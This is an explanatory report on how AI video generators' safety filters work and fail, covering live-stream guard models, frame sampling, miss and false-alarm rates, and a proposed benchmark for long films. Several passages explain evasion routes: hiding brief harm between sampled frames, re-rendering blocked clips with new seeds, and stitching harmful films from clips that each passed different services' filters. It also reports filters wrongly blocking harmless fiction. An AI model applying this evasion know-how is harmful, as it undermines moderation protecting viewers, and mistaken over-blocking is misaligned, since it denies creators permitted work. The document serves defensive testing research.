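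Almost all of these categories describe subject matter. One is a general "video safety violation", which might cover a harmful sequence, but the guidelines don't define it further. They also don't give the number of frames scored or the share of harmful videos missed.

Google's newer video generator accepts text, images, audio and video, so a user can combine inputs in all the ways that guard models had trouble with in *Multi2AV-Safety*. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), mentions "advanced production filters" but doesn't describe them. Specialists from outside the development team looked for weaknesses, as did automated systems on a larger scale, but the card doesn't report what they found.

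Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* reports that the company's tests found no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1. To judge how safe the Lite version is, a customer would still need to know how much harm Veo 3.1 misses.

Google recognises that an acceptable request can lead to a harmful video. Its *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of someone who asks for a video of a civil conflict and gets extreme gore. NVIDIA cites the same risk as its reason for checking its output. In the developer forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a reply based on Google's documentation says that finished videos also go through a memorisation check, which looks for copied training material.

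### Features that companies hold back

Some harm is so hard to detect that companies restrict the feature that could produce it. Gemini Omni Flash can change what a person says in an existing video, but Google DeepMind restricted this feature at launch while it studied how to offer it safely. A filter would struggle to catch such an edit because the person is real, the new words may be harmless, and nothing in the clip shows that the person never said them.

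OpenAI was similarly cautious when it launched Sora 2. It restricted uploads of video and of images containing realistic people, and blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed through a likeness-sharing feature. By March 2026, according to OpenAI, users could animate photographs of family and friends if they declared that they had the consent of the people pictured. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but no filter can verify that declaration from a photograph.

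Other limits may help filtering by accident. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* reports that a later version, Omni 1.1 Flash, accepts reference videos of only three seconds. The article describes this as a creative limitation, but it also means a filter has much less footage to check.

### Checking a video while someone watches it

Runway, a company that makes video generators for film-makers and other users, normally shows a clip only after checking the finished result. It can't do that when the user watches the video as the model creates it. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the system that Runway built before releasing its more powerful live models:

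1. Classifiers check the request and any uploaded image or video. They have to work faster than usual, because the user expects the video to start almost immediately.
2. While the video plays, the system sends frames to a guard model. If the model finds prohibited content, the stream stops.
3. Before the user can download or share the video, the system runs a final check that takes the whole video into account.

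McDowell says the final check is needed because a frame may seem fine alone but be a problem in the context of the full video. Cao and colleagues demonstrated that weakness on open models, and this commercial service designed the check to address it.

The guard model is CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi. It is an open Gemma model with a small set of extra trained weights. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion each time it runs, so it is about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than half a second on average.

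In Runway's tests, the input check stopped the most problematic content. Some borderline requests passed it and produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. McDowell doesn't say how many requests did this.

The post puts the viewer's exposure at under a second in one place and under half a second in another. Both can be true, because the exposure includes the wait for the next checked frame as well as the review itself. Suppose the system sends a frame every 0.5 seconds and each review takes 0.4 seconds. If nudity first appears in a frame that the system sends, the viewer sees it for 0.4 seconds. If it appears just after a frame has gone, the viewer sees it for almost

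0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 seconds.

The actual interval between checked frames isn't public. Reviews take half a second on average, so some take longer. An obscene gesture lasting a quarter of a second could be over before the system returned a verdict, or the system might not check it at all.

### The trade between delay and context

A live guard can check earlier frames along with the newest one without waiting for more video, though the extra computation may slow its decision a little. If a child's hand is approaching a hot stove, for example, the guard could examine the last two seconds, which show the child crossing the kitchen. But those frames don't show whether the child will touch the burner or pull away. The guard can stop the stream based on a prediction, which will sometimes cut off a harmless scene, or it can wait, in which case the viewer sees what happens.

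A service could delay the video by two seconds, so that the guard could check the outcome of many short actions before the viewer saw it. The delay would hardly bother someone watching a finished film. But people use live generation to steer a scene as it unfolds, and every instruction would take two seconds longer to show any effect.

McDowell doesn't mention a deliberate delay, or say whether the guard receives earlier frames along with the current one. If the guard judges each frame alone, the live check can't detect harm that depends on the order of frames, and only the final check might catch it.

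By then the user has already watched the video. The final check can still keep a humiliating fake from spreading, unless the user has recorded the screen, but it can't protect a viewer with photosensitive epilepsy from flashing they have already seen.

The table compares Runway's account with the documents from OpenAI and Google.

| | Sora 2, per OpenAI | Veo and Omni Flash, per Google Cloud and Google DeepMind | Runway's live video, per McDowell |
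|---|---|---|---|
| Finished picture | Frames and a scene description | Filters, not described further | Frames during the stream, then the whole video |
| Sound | Transcript | Not described | Not described |
| Number of frames scored | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Tests with reordered frames | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Harmful videos missed | 0.3% to 4.9% | Not given | Not given |

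A service with a blank entry may still consider the order of events. Companies have a reason to keep some details private, since publishing a sampling interval would help people hide harm between the checked frames. That reason is weaker for miss rates, which OpenAI has published.

### Outside tests of refusals

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 hateful requests to four video generators in 2025. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that Sora 2 refused the most, 30, but still made videos for the other 40%. Veo 3 refused 10, a generator from the company Hedra refused 2, and the original Sora refused none.

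With so few requests, Sora 2's refusal rate of 60% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The new version refused several requests that ADL had shared with OpenAI after an earlier round of testing. That is a real improvement, but the refusal rate might have been lower on requests that OpenAI had never seen.

All the requests contained extremist terms or referred to extremist symbols or people, so a prompt filter had something to detect. It may have nothing to detect when a request describes a series of innocent-looking steps. The test measured refusals, and some of the videos the tools did make followed the request only loosely. Since every request was hateful, a tool that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

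Hedra responded that it bans people who try to get around its safeguards and uses several outside companies for moderation, according to JNS's *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew hatred, violent content, ADL says*. Runway also relies on an outside company for its live check. If several services buy the same guard model, they may miss the same kinds of harm.

The generators ADL tested are old by late 2026, but newer ones aren't necessarily stricter. Seedance 2.0 produced the intended harmful scene for about a third of the requests in *Multi2AV-Safety*. For still images, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated a test from the spring on six generators and found real improvement at only one company.

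### Videos of coaches and young athletes

A case from November 2026 shows how movement can change the meaning of an ordinary scene. In *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found many Facebook accounts devoted to AI videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately. Some of the athletes looked like teenagers. When users reported the videos, Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that they didn't break its rules. It changed its decision after Futurism, which published the article, followed up.

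Coaches often support athletes with their hands, so a still of a hand on a gymnast's back may look normal. A video also shows where the hand moves, how long it stays and whether the touch helps with the exercise. According to Harrison Dupré, the athletes react as though nothing is wrong, which could mislead a filter that looks for signs of distress.

Recognising the abuse didn't always depend on the order of frames. The contact ranged from unnecessary to obviously abusive, and a single frame would probably be enough to recognise the worst of it. Meta also reversed its decision on the same material, which suggests that detection was only part of the problem. Even a detector that tracked every movement correctly would need a policy that treats this kind of touching as abuse.

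Meta's decisions concerned videos already online. The tools that generated them either had no output check or had one that let the videos through.

### When filters block fiction

Filters also block harmless work. In the Google forum post *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives*, a developer describes an animated documentary scene set in the 1940s that Veo rejected three times in a row. The developer says the scene contained no violence. Google's error message attributed the failure to the audio and listed the cause as either safety filters or "other processing issues", so the developer couldn't tell whether a filter had blocked the scene or what to change.

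Researchers at the University of Chicago found similar frustration in more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools of all kinds. Users generally thought that the tools blocked obviously malicious content well, but fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. People with a complaint are more likely to post, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common mistaken blocks are. The researchers also found that few companies' policies explained exactly how to report a mistake or appeal.

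Runway has tried to make its rules clearer for film-makers. The policy tracker ConductAtlas records a gore clause in the company's content policy from May 2026, with dismemberment and exposed organs among its examples. Runway updated its policies on 12 November to state that sword fights, shootouts and horror are acceptable in fiction, according to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026). It still restricts gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and the sexualisation of minors.

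The filters may not have changed much. gen-ai.news describes the update as an effort to bring the written rules closer to what Runway's systems already allowed.

The order of events matters more when a service allows gore in context but not without it. Suppose the bloodiest frame of a film's sword fight scores 0.62 for gore, and the bloodiest frame of a clip made to threaten a real person scores 0.55. A per-frame check with a threshold of 0.65 will pass both. To separate them, a filter needs to identify what the rest of the video is about, and perhaps who the person is.

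Runway also let users report harmless videos that the filter blocked and harmful ones that it missed. These reports could provide evidence from real use, which laboratory tests lack. But far more of them will probably be about blocked videos, because people whose harmless videos are blocked have a reason to complain, while people who wanted a prohibited video and got it have a reason not to report it. If Runway adjusted its thresholds to match the number of complaints, the filter would gradually become more lenient, even if it was already missing too many harmful videos.

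## What is untested for videos that last minutes?

Researchers have tested safety filters mostly on generated clips of four to six seconds, but some generators now make stories that last a minute or longer. A filter has more chances to block something harmless by mistake in a longer video. Harm can also come from the combination of scenes several minutes apart.

### Short clips, long stories

Four of the main safety tests used this material:

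| Test | Clip length | Sound | Shots | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, order-dependent harm | About 4 seconds | No | Usually one | 64 clips, plus shuffled versions of the harmful ones |
| Cao, Ding and colleagues, streaming video | About 5 seconds, with a longer run of 16 | No | Usually one | 225 of 599 streams |
| Zhang and colleagues, VSG-Safe | 150 frames on average | No | One or several | Half of 340 clips |
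| *Multi2AV-Safety* | 5 to 6 seconds | Yes | One intended scene | Harmless requests, for testing guards |

No row combines sound, several shots and harmless finished clips. Single shots are common because basic video models tend to produce continuous footage. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *NarrLV* that developers exclude videos with cuts from training data. The generated clips in VMDT and in the SafeLens tests by Nahin and colleagues were also short.

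Computing time is one likely reason for the lack of tests. Feng and colleagues report that the larger Wan2.1 model needs about 110 minutes on one data-centre processor to make a single video. At that speed, generating one clip for each of their 360 test requests would take 660 hours, and a safety test with four seeds per request would take 2,640 hours.

Faster systems weaken that excuse. *Advancing Narrative Long Video Generation via Training-Free Identity-Aware Memory* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAMFlow, which turns six successive requests into a 60-second video in 157 seconds. *Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (Mao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes MovieGrid, which makes 1,616 frames at once, or about 54 seconds of video at the frame rate of its training footage. Its videos contain eight detected shots on average.

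A variant of MovieGrid generates videos of 6,464 frames, or about 3.6 minutes, but reduces the picture to 320 by 192 pixels. A knife might cover only a few pixels at that size, so a per-frame check that works well on sharp clips would need retesting.

### What long-video benchmarks score

Existing benchmarks for long video measure whether a video looks good and tells the requested story. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-5 and human reviewers to find and rewrite blood, violence and other sensitive content in the test requests for *LoCoT2V-Bench*. A good score on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a generator handles harmful stories safely.

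| Benchmark | Test material | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, LoCoT2V-Bench | 234 detailed requests based on real videos of 30 to 60 seconds | Picture quality, match to the request, consistency, motion and storytelling |
| Feng and colleagues, NarrLV | 360 requests with one to six narrative steps each | Whether the requested people, objects and events appear and connect |
| Liu and colleagues, NarraStream-Bench | 324 scripts of 60 seconds, each in six parts | 11 measures of picture quality, consistency and instruction-following |
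| Mao and colleagues, MovieGrid's story set | 89 stories in five visual styles | Consistency within and between shots, appearance, motion and match to the story |

None of the four rates how safe the output is. Their results still matter for safety testing, because a generator has to be able to follow a plot to complete a harmful story. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 systems, and the best, Kling 3.0, scored only 56.9 out of 100 for matching the details of a request. As generators improve, their videos will match more of the harmful stories that people request.

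In the same tests, no system scored above 55 for keeping characters' appearance consistent, while nearly all scored above 95 for backgrounds. A detector like VSG-Safe has to recognise a man who picked up a knife when he returns three shots later, and it may record him as someone else if his face and jacket have changed.

IAMFlow might help solve this problem. A language model lists the people and objects in each request and gives each one an identity number that lasts for the whole video. A second model then checks the rendered frames and corrects the descriptions. Liu and colleagues built this list to keep characters looking the same, but a safety filter could in principle use it to track those characters from scene to scene.

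### How false alarms grow with length

Suppose a filter checks a ten-minute film twice a second, which means scoring 1,200 images. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

Under the highest-score rule, this filter would therefore block about 70% of harmless ten-minute films. If it scored only eight images from each film, it would block 0.8%.

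| Length | Images at two a second | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1 minute | 120 | 11.3% |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 69.9% |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 99.9% |

To block only 5% of harmless ten-minute films, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless image in 23,000. With eight images per film, the limit would be one in 156.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms to that level, but it would also let more harmful images through. Checking fewer images would also miss more harmful scenes. Eight evenly spaced images in a ten-minute film are about 86 seconds apart, and the chance that one of them falls in a particular one-second scene is roughly 1.3%.

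Real errors aren't independent, so the 70% figure doesn't predict how many harmless films a filter would block. If a classifier mistakes red stage lighting for blood, it will probably make the same mistake in every frame of that scene. If one harmless film in 100 had a tenth of its images wrongly flagged and the other 99 had none, the average error rate would still be 0.1% per image, but the filter would block 1% of films instead of 70%. However, the blocked films may all be of one kind, such as surgical training or boxing, and the filter would then reject nearly everything their makers produce.

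The streaming study by Cao, Ding and colleagues gives a little evidence of such clustering. Their automatic judge scored each stream in seven chunks of about three-quarters of a second and flagged 0.89% of harmless chunks. Independent errors at that rate would affect about 6% of harmless streams, but the judge stopped only 3.1%. The comparison is rough because the two rates may not come from exactly the same streams, and five-second streams are too short to show how errors cluster over ten minutes.

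A second, more accurate check can clear many false alarms. In the same study, a lightweight guard uses the generator's internal state to flag suspicious chunks, and a video-language model examines only those. With the larger of two budgets for the 16-second streams, the system examined an average of 19.7 of the 249 frames in a harmless stream and stopped one of 236 such streams.

That low false-alarm rate doesn't show how often the system would stop harmless films. If every 16-second stretch of a ten-minute film independently carried the same risk of a false alarm, the system would stop about 15% of harmless films. Because this estimate rests on a single false alarm, the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 60%.

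Harmful frames also reached viewers more often in longer streams. With the smaller budget, viewers saw no harmful frames in 81% of harmful streams at five seconds, but in only 62% at 16 seconds. Even when the video-language model checked every chunk, the share fell from 90% to 83%. No one knows how these shares change beyond 16 seconds.

A service can reduce the damage from false alarms by holding back only the flagged scene or sending it to a human reviewer. If the flag is wrong, the film-maker loses a few seconds of footage instead of the whole film. This works less well for harm built across scenes, because the earlier scenes may already make the meaning clear without the last one.

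### Can a model follow a whole film?

*NEST* (Asgarov, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand events in 1,005 full-length films averaging 98 minutes. Its example of a long-range link is between a character losing a job early in the film and going through a breakup much later. A safety filter has to make the same kind of link when a scene looks harmless unless the viewer remembers an earlier one.

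Without training on the dataset, the models did very badly at finding events:

- Given a scene, the best model scored below 8% for naming its main event.
- Given a description of an event, the best model scored below 6% for finding the right scene in the film, which has about 160 on average.
- Given an event, the best model scored below 11% for filling in who did what to whom, and where.

The models did better when the researchers gave them two events and asked how the events were related. The best F1 was 34.2%, and training on the dataset raised it to 49.2%. This suggests that a safety filter may have more trouble finding the relevant scenes than connecting them.

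These scores don't mean that a filter would miss more than 90% of harmful stories. Models had to name events using a fixed list of verbs, and about 17% of events in the human-labelled films had no exact match on it. AI models also wrote most of the reference labels, and even trained people agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.57. Paired events are 32 minutes apart on average, about the same as two random moments in a 98-minute film, so this average doesn't show how far apart a cause and its consequence usually are.

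Reading limits explain part of the difficulty. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, express the limit as

*N* × *P* + *L* ≤ *B*,

where *N* is the number of frames, *P* the number of tokens per frame, *L* the length of the written instructions and *B* the most tokens the model can accept. If a frame takes up 196 tokens, the 1,200 images from a ten-minute film need 235,200. Many models compress each frame to a quarter of its tokens, which brings the total down to 58,800 but can erase small details. A 98-minute film at two frames a second would need about 576,000 tokens even after compression.

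Developers therefore drop most of the frames. When Asgarov and colleagues trained a model on full films, they gave it one frame every ten seconds. An obscene gesture lasting a quarter of a second would have a 2.5% chance of appearing in one of those frames.

In practice, sparse sampling causes models to miss harm. Cao, Song and colleagues added clearly visible violence, crime or pornography to ordinary videos and had five models summarise them. In most cases, the summaries omitted the harmful material more than 90% of the time. The models also missed harm that appeared in every frame, so reading more frames would only partly fix the problem. A model asked directly about safety might have done better, and all five models are old by late 2026.

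Tests on uploaded videos come closer to real moderation. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examines potentially harmful teen videos on Douyin and Kwai. Its detector sampled each video at several rates, with one pass per rate. Recall was highest, up to 96.57% with a precision of about 92%, when a video counted as harmful if any pass flagged it. But this is the same highest-score rule, and each extra pass over a long film would add chances for a false alarm. Both platforms are also best known for short videos.

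*UNIVID* (2026), which describes a moderation model for video platforms, acknowledges the risk of sampling failures. That risk grows with video length if the number of sampled frames stays fixed.

### Films assembled from clips that passed

A user who wants a ten-minute film can make it from 120 five-second clips. If a service wrongly blocks 5% of harmless clips, it will block about six of them. The user can render those six again with new seeds. Someone making a harmful film can do the same, so every blocked scene gets further chances to pass.

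Wang and colleagues built harmful videos from harmless scenes, so even if the service judges every clip correctly, a pass for each one is weak evidence that the whole film is safe.

The clips may also come from different companies. In the earlier example, one service could make the clip of football supporters walking to a match and another could make the clip of pigs at a trough. The user could then join them on a home computer and add laughter from a third service. Each company would have checked only its own part, not the finished film. The first chance to check the whole film comes in the editing software or on the platform where the user posts it, but neither has the original requests unless someone passes them on.

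A single service can keep earlier clips and requests and judge each new one in that context. It needs that context because some long videos come from a series of requests. Cao, Ding and colleagues changed the request partway through 360 five-second streams. Their judge found harm in 33.8% of the streams that switched to a harmful request, compared with 5.0% of those that switched to another harmless one.

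The low-compute guard reacted too slowly to these switches. Across harmful streams and controls, an average of 10.93 harmful frames would have reached the viewer with no defence. That fell to 6.63 when the guard selected which chunks to examine, and to 1.48 when the video-language model examined every chunk. The guard relies on the generator's internal state, which still held traces of the harmless opening after the picture had changed. A longer video with a longer harmless opening might make this delay worse, but the study didn't test this.

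MovieGrid renders 16 stretches of a story side by side in one large picture and puts them in order afterwards. A per-frame check on the large picture would score 16 separate moments as one image, so a service using MovieGrid would have to run its filter on the finished film.

### What a useful test would include

A test for long videos should consist mainly of pairs of stories that use the same shots in a different order. For example, a pupil reading aloud in class mispronounces a word, and eight minutes later the other pupils mock the mistake by chanting the word and laughing. If the chant comes first, the class has invented a silly word during a game, and the pupil later joins in the joke by slipping it into the reading. Each shot is harmless on its own, and the two films contain identical pictures and sounds.

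A filter would get credit for a pair only if it blocked the harmful film and passed the harmless one. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. A filter that blocked everything would score zero, as would any filter that judged every frame but ignored their order. Using the same shots in both films would also save money, because the researchers would render each shot only once.

Researchers should place the two key scenes next to each other in some versions of a test video and one, five or eight minutes apart in others, with neutral scenes in between. They should vary the total length separately. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a filter failed because it didn't retain information from the first scene or because it sampled too few frames from a longer video.

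Each film also needs shuffled versions as controls. Cao and colleagues shuffled individual frames, which destroyed the motion as well as the order. In a film with many shots, researchers can shuffle whole shots instead, which keeps the movement and sound within each shot intact. People would have to label the shuffled films too, because the shots may still form a harmful story in some new orders.

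A weak generator can look safe, so the researchers also need to confirm that each film contains the intended events. They could adapt the method of Zheng and colleagues, which checks whether a scene exists and only then checks for the people and actions in it. The test would also need fresh seeds and a published judging rule, as tests on short clips do.

Human labels should include time stamps. One group of viewers would watch the whole film with sound, mark when the harm becomes clear, and note which earlier scene they relied on. Another group would see the shots separately, to check that each is harmless alone. The audit by Cao, Ding and colleagues is a useful starting point because at least three people judged every chunk of 70 complete streams, which let the researchers work out when the harm began. But the reviewers saw six stills from each chunk, which wouldn't be enough for a story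 that depends on sound or on remembering an earlier scene.

Tests on long films need time stamps because a filter can block a harmful film by mistakenly flagging a harmless passage. A filter that raises a false alarm somewhere in 70% of harmless films would probably raise one in about 70% of harmful films too. If the test counted any block as a success, the filter would appear to have about 70% recall even if it never detected the actual harm. The test should count a block as a success only when the filter flags the harmful passage.

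AI judges can't yet safely replace these viewers. They often disagree with people even about short clips with sound. For long videos, Zheng and colleagues found that automatic and human scores correlated at 0.71 for picture quality, but only 0.49 for narrative flow. Liu and colleagues report higher correlations, from 0.81 to 0.91, but their volunteers ranked the output of three systems on 30 samples, which is easier than judging whether one story is harmful.

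False alarms should be measured per hour of harmless video, because a rate per video can't be compared across videos of different lengths. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* reports a false-positive rate of 4.30%. That would mean about five wrongly flagged videos per hour of footage if the harmless videos lasted 30 seconds each, but about one every four hours if they lasted ten minutes each.

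The test should also report the share of films blocked, because three false alarms in an hour could all fall in one ten-minute film or in three different ones. The harmless set should include crime dramas, war documentaries, boxing matches and medical training, where errors are most likely to cluster. The set also has to be large, because a filter that blocked none of 60 harmless ten-minute films (ten hours of footage) could still have a true error rate of about 5%.

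A simpler test that needs no harmful material could come first. *AVOC* (2026) tests what models detect in long recordings by hiding a random six-digit number in a video drawn from a recording more than an hour long. The number appears either as a caption on a single frame or in a spoken sentence at the same volume as the rest of the soundtrack, at 11 positions from beginning to end. A service could hide similar numbers in its own test films and ask its guard model to report them. Finding a number is much easier than following a story, but a guard model that can't find one has little chance of catching a brief harmful scene at the same point.
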